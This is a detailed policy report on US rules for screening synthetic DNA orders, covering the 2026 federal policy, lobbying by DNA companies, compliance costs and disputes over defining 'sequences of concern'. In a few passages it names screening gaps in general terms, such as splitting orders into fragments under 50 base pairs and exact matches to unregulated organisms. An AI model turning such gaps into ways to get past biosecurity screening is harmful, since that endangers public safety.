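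According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of suppliers. A supplier must send each order of 50 nucleotides or more to a "Screener", a screening system that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Providers, machine manufacturers and resellers can meet these requirements individually or jointly, so a reseller may be able to rely on checks by the company that made the DNA.

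NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences to look for, according to NTI. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse unauthorised jobs, but can run offline to a limited extent under conditions NIST has verified. The 2024 Framework required manufacturers to check who bought a machine but put much weaker controls on what the machine could make.

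The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will all be in force in October 2027, about a year after the 2024 Framework would have made 50-nucleotide screening a condition of funding. The policy will then supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance. However, NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist now at Stanford who co-wrote the 2007 options study, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly, 王 reports.

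Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The White House wants agencies to carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that the policy provides no way to achieve this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening.

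The White House accepted the companies' argument but did not give them the remedy they wanted. NTI reports that the White House acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, as Ansa's chief executive had complained to Congress. But the policy removes that disadvantage only for sales to federally funded buyers.

The companies' clearest public positions date from before the policy. In June, FAI stressed that its letter had "crucially" been signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, and those signatories wanted more than the White House delivered in November. The recorded reactions from November come mainly from specialists and their funders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder but that someone could still buy many pieces shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers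 and join them. He hoped companies would respond by screening all their customers. Monrad and colleagues, at the funder Sentinel Bio, also see short pieces as the next problem, because new methods make it easier to assemble genomes from oligos. They are supporting work on screening ever shorter fragments and on securing the benchtop machines that make them. Oligo makers, which the 2010 guidance did not cover at all, would do much of the extra work.

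### Requests and outcomes

In this table, "commenters" are people or organisations that the published summaries do not identify.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to screen, using an official list | John Mulligan of Blue Heron, 2005 | No duty for the whole market; NIST to maintain a list under the 2026 policy |
| A list of approved customers | Commenters, 2009–10 and 2020 | Refused in 2010; in 2023 HHS suggested that customers send evidence in advance |
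| A right to appeal refused orders | Commenters, 2009–10 | Refused |
| A minimum longer than 200 base pairs | Commenters, 2009–10 | Refused |
| No minimum length for double-stranded DNA | Participants in the January 2010 science meeting | Accepted in 2010; 50 nucleotides became the minimum in 2023 |
| Screening of oligos | Commenters, 2009–10 and 2020 | Refused in 2010; accepted in 2023 for those of 50 nucleotides or more |
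| A similarity threshold instead of best match | Commenters, 2009–10 | Refused; in 2023 HHS kept best match and encouraged better tools |
| Federal funding tied to screening | The federal advisory board, 2006; the consortium's Damon Terrill, 2010 | Adopted in 2024 with self-attestation; outside verification added in 2026 |
| Exemption for harmless sequences from regulated organisms | Stakeholders, 2024 | Accepted in September 2024 |
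| The funding condition written into law | Weathers, 2025 | Not enacted by late 2026 |
| Screening for all US buyers | Executives of Twist, Ansa and ATUM, among others, 2026 | Not in the 2026 policy; bills before Congress |

The named companies had the most success requesting conditions on public funding and the least requesting a duty on every company. The advisory board had wanted the funding condition before the consortium did, so the government's adoption of it is not clearly due to the industry. Because the government never imposed the general duty, companies that preferred to avoid one also got the outcome they wanted, without having to say so in public.

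### Eight years, three years, eight years

The eight-year period for keeping screening records may be a small victory for the consortium. Under the consortium's 2009 protocol, members were to keep them for eight years, and HHS recommended the same period in 2010. In 2023 HHS reduced the minimum to three years, while encouraging companies to keep records for eight if they could. The 2024 Framework also required three. The consortium kept the eight-year period in its September 2024 protocol, and the White House returned to eight years in 2026.

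The numbers alone do not show that the companies persuaded the government to return to their position, though they did have something to gain. A consortium member that already kept records for eight years would have little to change, while a competitor that had relied on the three-year minimum would have to keep them longer.

But HHS had taken the eight-year figure in 2010 from a statute of limitations, so that companies would keep records for as long as prosecutors could use them. Officials could have returned to the same law in 2026 without consulting the consortium's protocol. They also had newer reasons to want older records, because the 2026 policy relies on federal testing and penalties, whereas the Framework had relied on signed statements. HHS had still preferred eight years in its 2023 advice.

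The reduction to three years is also hard to attribute. Respondents in 2020 had asked HHS to clarify what they should keep, and the 2023 guidance did so. Epstein and colleagues do not list a shorter period among the main requests. Britain also chose three years in its 2024 guidance, which suggests that officials could find this period reasonable without pressure from American companies. If the consortium had wanted a shorter period to save its members money, it could have adopted one in version 3, but it did not.

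The same retention period could also cover different records under different rules. The consortium's members must keep the screening result for every gene they are asked to make. HHS's three-year retention advice concentrated on orders containing sequences of concern. Under the 2026 policy, CITI Program explains, suppliers must keep the required screening records and records of their interactions with customers. The open letter of June 2026 had asked for more, including sequence data from orders that looked harmless. A company could therefore keep the records required by one rule for eight years and still lack some required by another.

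### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The retention figures match because the government and the companies could draw on the same law. In other cases, officials suggested the idea first. HHS was already considering extending its guidance beyond double-stranded DNA when it asked in 2020 whether it should. Respondents agreed, and HHS made the change. Their support may have strengthened the case inside the government, but the fact that they commented before the policy changed does not show that the idea came from them.

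Advisers can also repeat the government's own wording back to it. EBRC told OSTP that it supported "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, but it was quoting Trump's order, which had repeated the phrase from Biden's. If the phrase appears in later policy, that is not evidence that EBRC put it there.

A request's influence is especially hard to trace when many others asked for the same thing. By the time the White House chose 50 nucleotides in 2026, respondents to HHS had proposed 40 to 50, HHS had recommended 50, and the 2024 Framework had scheduled its adoption. The International Organization for Standardization had also used 50 base pairs in a 2024 standard for synthetic DNA, and NIST had led the American advisory group for that work. A company that had asked for 50 would have been one of many supporting it. NIST's new job of verifying screeners is also hard to trace to one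 request. Mehta and Hopkins recommended building on NIST's tests three months before the policy appeared, but Biden had already told NIST in 2023 to work on ways to assess compliance.

Changes between a draft and a final text are better evidence, especially if the government explains them. HHS dropped its 200-base-pair minimum in 2010 after critics called it arbitrary, and HHS agreed with them. OSTP exempted harmless sequences in 2024 after stakeholders complained about the first version. In both cases outsiders very probably changed federal policy. But the 2010 critics included academics as well as companies, and the people who wanted the 2024 exemption included researchers who would not profit from it. Crediting the industry would require a request that only companies had made, or an official's account of why a request succeeded.

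Comparing published texts can also miss influence. Companies had been talking to the FBI and other agencies for more than three years before HHS released its first draft. If they persuaded officials of something during that time, it was already in the draft, and they had no need to ask for it in their comments.

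## What screening costs and who gains from a mandate

A company's position on screening rules depends partly on how much screening costs it. Most of the cost is staff time, which does not get cheaper as the price of DNA falls. The size of the cost helps to show how much companies that screen would gain from a law requiring their rivals to do the same, and whether small companies could afford to comply.

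### Free software

The Common Mechanism, a free program from IBBIS, finds sequences of concern, looks for the regulated pathogen that best matches an order, and identifies harmless genes that a company can make without further checks. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of building screening tools among the barriers to screening that the program's developers wanted to remove.

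SecureDNA, another free system, keeps customers' sequences confidential. A program on the provider's computer cuts each order into short pieces, translates them into protein and turns the results into coded strings. Only the strings go to the central database. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) estimates that a very large provider, screening 300 billion base pairs a year, would spend $4,000 of that year's budget on cloud computing. At that rate, checking a 1,500-base gene costs about two thousandths of a cent. Central hardware costing $50,000 could screen all the DNA synthesized in the world for five years. These estimates cover computing but not staff.

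Companies can also pay someone else to screen. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) names Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN as the established sellers. Some sellers screen customers as well as sequences, so a provider that hires them buys labour along with software. The paper describes the tools as fairly cheap and human review as the larger expense. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a mandate, and the third was a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

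### The labour that follows a flag

In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute estimated that companies spent 87% of their screening time following up flagged orders with customers. Acelas cites that figure in a funding proposal, *AI to screen DNA orders*, and adds that companies report spending several hours of trained staff time on a flagged order. Acelas was raising money to automate the work, so it had reason to stress how slow the work was.

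Other estimates are lower. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer. With AI assistance, the check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each flagged order. RAND calls this figure cautious and notes that some companies quote $20.

These figures probably measure different tasks. A reviewer can look up a university, a publication list and a sanctions list in 15 minutes, but asking a customer for an explanation, reading it and asking again can take much longer.

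Few orders need this work. After consulting compliance staff at screening companies, RAND predicted that if screening were legally required, companies would flag 0.5 to 4% of orders, and 95 to 99% of those would pass review. At €100 per flag, that is €0.50 to €4 for each order received. The total cost still depends heavily on reviewers' time. In RAND's model of a mandatory scheme in 2036, a 10% increase in the time needed to check the customer behind a serious flag raises the cost of the whole scheme by about 9%.

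### One gene and one hour of follow-up

Consider again the university laboratory that orders a 1,500-base gene from a regulated bacterium. IFP puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210. Langenkamp's *Clarifying DNA Screening* gave an older price of 7 to 9 cents per base pair, or $105 to $135 for this gene. At 8 cents per base pair, the company receives $120. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a reviewer costs the company $60 an hour, including benefits and overheads.

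| Check on the customer | Cost | Share of a $120 sale |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted check, as cited by IFP | $1.18 | 1% |
| Human check, as cited by IFP | $14.04 | 12% |
| One hour of follow-up at the assumed wage | $60 | 50% |
| Three hours of follow-up at the assumed wage | $180 | 150% |

The $120 also has to pay for making the gene, so an hour of follow-up could turn the sale into a loss, and three hours certainly would.

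Follow-up costs are a much smaller share of sales when averaged across all the company's orders. If 2 orders in 100 need an hour each, follow-up costs $120 for every $12,000 of sales, or 1%. At a price of 4 cents per base, the same work would cost 2% of sales. At a dollar per base, it would have cost less than a tenth of 1%.

A large company can therefore truthfully call screening affordable, even though an employee handling a single cheap order has a strong incentive to keep the questions short. The average cost would be higher for a company that sells mainly to laboratories working on pathogens, because screening would flag more of its orders.

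### What customers pay

Customers spend time on screening too. In June 2025 NIST ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) for tests that detect the mpox and smallpox (variola) viruses. The provider found variola sequence in the order and required follow-up screening of NIST. When NIST sent the same order to other companies, they handled it in different ways.

IFP points out that a researcher who buys from three companies may have to prove the same credentials three times, and it wants a central system in which researchers would do this once. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government give approved screening companies its list of institutions registered to handle select agents, so that known researchers could skip later checks. Unlike the list of approved buyers that HHS rejected in 2010, this list already exists.

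Screening rules would also add work for universities. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), written from the perspective of university compliance administrators, reports that biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professional staff. These staff also review risky experiments, support animal research committees and respond to accidents. A university facility that makes DNA for campus laboratories would have to screen its own customers. If the rules also covered DNA already in freezers, a single laboratory might have tens of thousands of old samples to sort through.

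Universities also lack central control over much of their purchasing. Researchers often pay with institutional credit cards that need no prior approval, and tight budgets encourage them to choose the cheapest vendor, whether or not it screens.

RAND's estimates suggest that research would bear more of the cost of a European mandate than the companies would. The mandate would cost an average of €660 million a year over ten years, including €270 million for screening by the companies, €69 million for researchers' paperwork, and €310 million for delayed, abandoned or relocated research. The last figure is very uncertain, ranging from €10 million to more than €1 billion.

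In RAND's model, private costs are about 20% of the value of the DNA market, compared with 1% in the worked example. Part of the difference is customers' time. RAND also assumes, based on Canadian research into regulation in general, that a legal duty to screen adds costs for lawyers, managers and documentation that voluntary screening does not. These indirect costs are roughly one to three times the direct ones. Even so, RAND expects research budgets to rise by at most 0.2%, because synthetic DNA usually makes up less than 1% of them.

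RAND and an earlier British study both conclude that a mandate would be worth its cost. The British study, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in December 2025, found £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Two months later a minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the centre had been asked to present the study to officials and advisers (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). RAND found about €6 in benefits for every €1, but it adapted the British model, so its result is not independent confirmation. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, also helped pay for RAND's work. RAND's headline net benefit of €4.6 billion a year is its estimate for 2036, and the ten-year average is €3.5 billion.

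Both ratios include the value of avoiding a pandemic, which goes to the public. A company cannot charge for it.

### Why companies want their rivals to screen

Customers receive the same gene whether or not the company screens orders, but screening may mean more questions and a longer wait. A company that screens therefore has little chance of recovering the cost through higher prices. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in a January 2025 briefing sheet, *Gene Synthesis Screening*, that some US companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money, and that this gives them a market advantage. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

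With a common standard, companies would also know when they had done enough. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA providers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as adequate. Providers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors.

John Mulligan of Blue Heron asked for a legal duty to screen as early as 2005, so the companies did not simply prefer voluntary rules and later change their minds. Individual companies began publicly endorsing specific bills only later, when most large providers were already screening and a mandate would have required little new spending from them. As DNA became cheaper, the cost of follow-up had also become a larger part of each sale.

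Careless companies could plausibly undercut careful ones, but supporters of this claim offer little evidence of lost sales. Franz, one of Hovde's co-authors, wrote in the Washington Examiner that the American companies that lead in security also have the largest market shares. If so, rivals that don't screen have not done them great harm. Hovde and colleagues also say that the leaders of the bulk market get their main advantage from economies of scale in manufacturing. That advantage probably matters more than saving 1 or 2% on customer checks. Screening delays may hurt careful companies more than higher prices do, since companies also compete on delivery time.

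Foreign competition is another motive for supporting a mandate. Several researchers told Hovde and colleagues that US biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. In January 2026, only one Chinese provider had attested to following the 2024 Framework. A law covering every sale to an American customer would make foreign companies meet US standards or leave the US market. Hovde and colleagues put the US share of the global market at 55%, but in Mehta and Hopkins's estimate, 55% is the top of the range for all of North America.

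GenScript, one of the consortium's five founders, cannot easily be classed as either a careful American firm or a careless foreign one. In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the heads of the FBI and national intelligence to renew its concerns about the company, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Some politicians may want a screening law partly to counter Chinese competition, and consortium members would not all benefit equally from that.

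### From Maryland to H.R. 10197

A business association opposed Maryland's certification bill in 2021. California's 2022 law covered only purchasing guidance for state universities. In April 2023, the University of California issued its own memo on buying DNA and synthesis equipment.

State legislators have since proposed legal requirements. Mehta and Hopkins list a New York bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in January 2025 and a California bill that Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced in February 2026. These bills give companies another reason to want a federal law, because a provider that ships nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than several.

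Representative Eshoo and Senator Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023. It would have required companies to screen and federal agencies to buy only from verified providers. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd proposed another screening bill the same month, and the Senate included it in a pandemic preparedness package. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

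The most detailed proposal since then is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, explain that it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a campaign sheet, gives more detail:

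- The secretary would have a year to write the rules, and would have to update them at least every two years.
- Makers of synthesis machines would have to comply as well as companies that sell DNA.
- Companies would need a way to detect orders split between providers without exposing customers' data.
- Auditors would test companies, including by posing as attackers.
- Violations could cost an individual up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000.

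The bill would also create a "sandbox" in which companies and researchers could try new security methods without immediate risk of penalties.

Mehta and Hopkins cite Senator Cotton's announcement of the bill as evidence that Twist and Ginkgo endorse legislation of this kind. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the bill within a week, noting in *Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) that many leading US biotechnology firms already follow the standards it would set. That makes the bill look practical, but it also means most of the new work would fall on other firms.

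The bill had not moved beyond introduction by May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. PolicySoup's tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

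A narrower House bill had progressed further. The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick, would have NIST develop technical standards for screening but would not require companies to use them. House leaders listed an amended text for the week of 20 July 2026 under a procedure usually reserved for bills with broad support.

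| Proposal | Main effect | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland bill, 2021 | Certification of gene synthesis companies | Withdrawn |
| California AB 1963, 2022 | Purchasing guidance for state universities | In force |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Mandatory screening | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, 2023 | Screening requirements and guidance | Lapsed in January 2025 |
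| New York A3283A, 2025 | Mandatory screening | Still listed as a bill in October 2026 |
| H.R. 3029, 2025 | NIST screening standards | On the House list in July 2026 |
| California AB 1864, 2026 | Mandatory screening | Still listed as a bill in October 2026 |
| S. 3741, 2026 | Mandatory screening, audits and fines | Introduced; no further step by May 2026 |
| H.R. 10197, 2026 | Security of DNA synthesis in commerce | In a House committee in September 2026 |

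The current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then.

Lobbying disclosures show that at least one company, Twist Bioscience, lobbied on this legislation. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Twist Bioscience Corporation* lists both versions of the Securing Gene Synthesis Act among the bills that Twist's lobbyists reported, along with the Senate's 2023 pandemic preparedness bill. The lobbyists also reported contacting the House, HHS, NIST, the National Institutes of Health and the White House science office. Their lobbying covered other subjects too, including a bill on patents and several on research funding.

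The disclosures do not show Twist's position on any bill or how much it spent on each. Given its public endorsements, it probably supported mandatory screening. But a company can support a mandate and still lobby over which sequences it covers, who pays for audits and how large the fines are. Those details would strongly affect which companies gain.

### The case for expecting capture

Some compliance costs are the same for every company, because each one has to understand the rules, keep records, prepare for audits and connect the screening software to its ordering system. Suppose this costs $150,000 a year. A company with 500,000 orders a year would pay 30 cents per order, while one with 5,000 orders would pay $30, a quarter of the price of the $120 gene.

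A large company could therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its smaller rivals more. Its executives could sincerely believe that screening prevents attacks while also recognizing that the rule reduces competition from start-ups.

Large companies also have more influence over the details of a mandate. They can send staff to standards committees, and officials consult the people who already run screening systems. A standard based on those systems would require little change from the companies that built them. Fines could also favor large companies, which could survive a $750,000 penalty that might close a small one.

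Several supporters of mandatory screening accept part of this argument. RAND found that larger providers can generally absorb the requirements more easily. The Johns Hopkins centre asked Congress for money to offset initial costs, particularly for smaller providers. Mehta and Hopkins, who explicitly warn of capture, add that the government could shrink the market if it required outside screening services before there were reliable tests and enough screening firms. They want NIST to publish clear standards and the government to encourage more screening firms, so that a small provider could buy a service instead of building its own.

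### The reply from Hovde, Weathers and Franz

Hovde and colleagues, who published the fullest reply in January 2026, consider the fear of capture "largely unpersuasive", mainly because of the industry's structure. They say about four companies (Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market. Dozens of smaller companies make long or difficult sequences, and customers choose them for that ability. Screening is a small part of these companies' operating costs, so a large rival would gain little from screening more efficiently. Franz defended a mandate again in the Washington Examiner in February 2026.

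They add that free software lets new companies start screening cheaply, and that a clear standard would save small companies from having to work out what screening is adequate. Many companies already sell to federally funded researchers and would have to screen anyway. Regulators could also adjust the requirements to the size of the business. A start-up that works closely with each customer already knows who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and might only need to document this.

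The point about specialist companies is a good one. Ansa, for example, is a specialist and campaigns for a mandate. But the fact that four companies dominate the bulk market is weak evidence against capture. A few large firms can agree on a position more easily than many small ones, and at least three of these four have had leading roles in the same consortium. Fierce competition among them would not help a fifth company that could not afford to enter.

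Hovde and colleagues' account of human review implies that free software removes only the smaller part of the cost of screening. AI-assisted checks may reduce the rest. If a check costs $1.18, a small company can afford it, but the company still needs someone to decide the difficult cases and take responsibility for the result.

The argument from existing federal rules has grown stronger since January 2026, when the status of the 2024 Framework was unclear. Once the November 2026 policy takes full effect, companies that sell to federally funded buyers will have to pay most of these costs anyway. A wider mandate would then mainly affect companies that sell only to private customers.

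Lighter requirements for small companies would reduce the risk of capture, but they could leave the gaps that a mandate is supposed to close. Hovde and colleagues do not say how a regulator would check a start-up's "built-in" screening. Their evidence of industry support is also limited, because it comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation. That group is unlikely to include small companies that feared the cost.

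### Data that could settle the question

The most useful figure would be staff time per order, broken down by company size. It should separate quick checks from long correspondence with customers, and include the fixed cost of audits and records. Hovde and colleagues are probably right if small companies spend only slightly more per order than large ones, but free software has not solved the problem if small companies spend many times more.

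The federal policy will provide a partial test of capture, because from October 2027 companies will need certification to sell to federally funded buyers but not to private ones. A researcher could record how many small companies sell to each group, and how much, before and after that date. Capture would be more likely if small companies left the federally funded market while the largest ones gained customers there. Falling DNA prices could also drive small companies out, so the researcher would need to compare the changes with those in the private market.

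Researchers could test whether companies that skip screening undercut those that screen by asking both for price quotes on the same harmless gene. Delivery times would matter as much as prices.

Lobbying records would be better evidence of large companies' motives if they gave the companies' positions on particular clauses. Those that wanted only fair competition should be willing to support subsidies for small providers, free government tools and simpler paperwork for start-ups, while those that hoped to keep competitors out would have reason to oppose all of these.

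## Who decides which sequences are dangerous

Following up flagged orders is the main cost of screening, so the definition of a "sequence of concern" matters commercially. Under a broad definition, a company flags more orders, spends more staff time on them and questions more innocent customers. A narrow definition saves money, but the company may ship something hazardous without reviewing it. For sixteen years US officials left much of the work of defining the term to companies and their advisers, but in November 2026 the White House assigned it to a federal agency.

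### A harmless gene from a regulated bacterium

Suppose the university laboratory orders another gene from its regulated bacterium, one for an enzyme that helps the cell digest sugar. Harmless bacteria have the same gene with a few letters changed. A list-based definition covers any sequence that best matches a regulated organism, so the software flags the order and an employee has to review it. A function-based definition covers only sequences that researchers have shown to contribute to disease or toxicity, so the company can make the enzyme gene straight away.

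*Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), EBRC's report on workshops it ran for NIST, gives "housekeeping" genes like this one as examples of sequences that a list-based definition wrongly includes. Federal policy exempted a sequence that also occurred in an unregulated organism, but a slightly different version could still match the regulated organism best.

That exemption could also let dangerous sequences through. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, a comparison of screening programs, reports that pieces of some disease-related genes exactly match sequences in unregulated organisms, and cautions that such a match does not make a sequence harmless. A list of regulated organisms also omits harmful genes from unregulated organisms.

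Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for defining dangerous sequences by function in *The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern'*. They searched 4,817 published genomes from 25 species, nearly all of them bacteria, for sequences with a documented role in disease. In 22 of the species, these made up less than 1% of the genes. Fewer than two dozen of the anthrax bacterium's roughly 5,700 genes qualified. Viruses, by contrast, use almost their whole genome to exploit a host. In the virus that causes COVID-19, 24 of 27 proteins do so directly. Godbold and colleagues would therefore keep classifying viruses mainly by organism and apply the functional test to everything else.

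The anthrax figures probably exaggerate how much work a company would save, because customers don't order genes at random. Vaccine researchers have more reason to order a gene involved in disease than one for digesting sugar. A function-based definition could also add flags. By the same count, some close relatives of the anthrax bacterium have nearly as many disease-related sequences, and a company that screened by function alone would have to check orders for those too.

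The hardest cases are genes that nobody has studied. Researchers do not know the function of roughly 40 to 60% of predicted genes. Godbold and colleagues would treat these genes as harmless, except in viruses, until someone publishes evidence of harm. A provider "cannot know something that isn't known", they argue, and has no good reason to refuse the order. But one of their own examples, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, shows the risk. It uses about 300 genes to manipulate its host, and researchers know what fewer than half of them do. If researchers knew as little about a regulated organism's genes, a company using the functional test would ship genes that a list-based definition would have made it check.

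Godbold and colleagues would also require proof that a sequence causes harm, and would not accept an experiment showing only that a pathogen is weaker without it. One reason, according to *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern*, is that researchers have called ordinary metabolic and structural genes "virulence factors" because a pathogen needs them to survive in its host.

Some of the same scientists had been more cautious three years earlier. In *Categorizing Sequences of Concern by Function* (Godbold, Kappell and colleagues, 2022), they wrote that the clearest test is to put a sequence into a harmless microbe and see whether the microbe becomes more dangerous, but that researchers would never identify most sequences of concern this way. They thought it irresponsible to assume that a sequence that helps one pathogen cause disease would do nothing in another microbe. Requiring direct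 proof would reduce false alarms for companies, but it would also clear sequences that nobody had tested because the experiment was too risky.

### A database the government would not build

In 2006 the federal biosecurity board reported that scientists did not agree on how to identify the sequences associated with select agents. It suggested that experts study a function-based approach.

In 2010, HHS declined to supply a database or widen its definition, saying that nobody could yet write objective criteria for judging danger in unregulated organisms. The lists of regulated organisms at least had the force of law. Epstein and colleagues add that restricting a microbe's DNA could seem illogical when no rule restricted the microbe itself.

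HHS also cited the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), which concluded that the government could not base accurate oversight on predictions of what a sequence does. But the study also found that existing technology was good enough for a "yellow flag" system, which would give guidance on sequences of concern without regulating them as select agents. The government therefore had good scientific grounds for not relying on predictions, but weaker grounds for not starting an advisory list.

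The IGSC built its own Regulated Pathogen Database, which combines US select agents with other countries' lists of regulated pathogens and the list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls. Annual updates are meant to add any gene sequences that "authoritative bodies" have identified as potentially hazardous. Governments therefore still chose the organisms, and the companies turned the names into sequences that software could search.

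The consortium made the database for its members, so other companies had to buy or build something else. In 2020, respondents told HHS that companies were applying the federal guidance inconsistently without an official list. They thought a government database could list sequences by function, although others pointed out that it would be hard to keep current.

In its April 2022 draft, HHS moved towards defining dangerous sequences by their function, and many commenters supported a central database. In the final version of October 2023, HHS put regulated organisms back at the core of the definition. It recommended that companies also screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity "as soon as it is practical", and wrote in its notice that the practice "should evolve to encompass" this wider screening (Federal Register, 2023).

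HHS again left the database to industry and others, provided they took steps to prevent its misuse. Outsiders had asked the government to write the list in 2010, 2020 and 2022, without success. This counts against the view that the companies seized control of the definition. An official list would have saved them money, so they had little reason to prevent one.

### How officials narrowed the 2024 Framework

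The April 2024 Framework still relied mainly on lists to define sequences of concern. A sequence qualified if it best matched a select agent or an organism or toxin on the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an interagency group was to assess the science before a wider definition took effect in October 2026.

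The September revision kept the same definition but let providers identify some harmless sequences as "exempted sequences" and skip the check on whether the customer was legitimate. The Johns Hopkins guide and EBRC both describe the change this way, and OSTP's own note supports their account. Epstein and colleagues see a larger change, calling the revision a significant break with earlier policy.

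In practice, companies could choose which sequences to exempt. A company with enough biologists could draw up a long list of exemptions and avoid many reviews, while one without them might find it safer to check everything. OSTP allowed exemptions for sequences that posed "no known" risk, which could include a gene nobody had studied as well as one researchers had shown to be harmless.

It is unclear who persuaded OSTP. Epstein and colleagues cite the article by Godbold and colleagues, but it came out too late to have influenced OSTP, so officials must have heard its argument some other way. Two likely routes are the email address OSTP had set up for comments and EBRC's NIST-funded workshops, which ran from April to September 2024.

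At the time, NIST was preparing a set of test sequences to help providers judge whether their screening met the Framework. It gave an early version to several developers of screening software. Their programs cleared many sequences that NIST had expected them to flag, because the developers were already ignoring harmless sequences from regulated organisms, before OSTP allowed this narrower definition. After discussions between agencies, NIST made a second set to fit the narrower definition, taking the sequences to flag from public database entries linked to disease or to evading a host's defences.

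EBRC reports that some developers treated a sequence from a regulated organism as "innocent until proven guilty" while others did the reverse, and that a discussion of this question at the September workshop led to a manuscript. That manuscript is very probably the article by Godbold and colleagues, which NIST lists under the title *Innocent Until Proven Guilty*. Four of the twelve members of the workshops' planning committee co-wrote the article: James Diggans of Twist, Craig Bartling of Battelle, Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid and Sheng Lin-Gibson of NIST. The feedback that influenced OSTP therefore probably came from much the same group, although OSTP's note doesn't name anyone.

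The manuscript has 23 authors:

| Employer | Authors | Part in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Universities (Birmingham, Georgetown, Rice, George Mason, MIT) | 5 | Research |
| RTX BBN | 4 | Sells screening software |
| Signature Science | 3 | Contractor that catalogues disease-related sequences |
| NIST | 3 | Federal standards agency |
| Battelle | 2 | Sells screening software |
| EBRC | 2 | Ran the 2024 workshops |
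| Aclid | 1 | Sells screening software |
| SecureDNA | 1 | Provides free screening software |
| IBBIS | 1 | Provides free screening software |
| Twist Bioscience | 1 | Makes DNA |

Only one of the 23 works for a company that makes DNA, so this was not simply the synthesis industry asking for less work. Seven work for companies that sell screening software, whose interest is less obvious. Anyone can download the sequences of a regulated organism, but a definition based on function requires a catalogue of what individual genes do. Such a definition would make these catalogues more valuable, and Battelle has already built one.

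Other authors had little reason to favour the companies. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, for example, had published a test of DNA companies that the IGSC called misleading. Agreement between Esvelt and Diggans, the IGSC's chair, is fairly good evidence that the scientific argument for exempting harmless genes is sound. It is weaker evidence about unstudied genes, because there the authors were choosing who should bear the risk.

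### The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium

While federal policy was changing, an IGSC working group had begun sorting sequences itself. It originally set out to learn whether members could test their screening on a common set of sequences. In a mid-2024 roadmap, the group complained that governments had not made clear which sequences to flag, citing proteins of unknown function as an example. It recommended basing the tests on the Regulated Pathogen Database at first. Later in 2024, the group became the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC).

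The SBRC sorts sequences into those that companies should flag, those they need not flag, and those whose status is undefined. EBRC says the group used "rough consensus", a method borrowed from the engineers who set internet standards. Members try to settle the main objections but do not need everyone to agree. The working group wanted regulators and pathogen experts, as well as companies, to take part.

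In a 2025 paper, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN and Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS, proposed that governments enforce screening for the sequences on which experts agree, while research continues on the others. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary by a former employee of Signature Science, reports that experts who examined the IGSC's test sequences agreed on about 76% and disputed only 5%. Scientists knew too little about the rest to classify them confidently.

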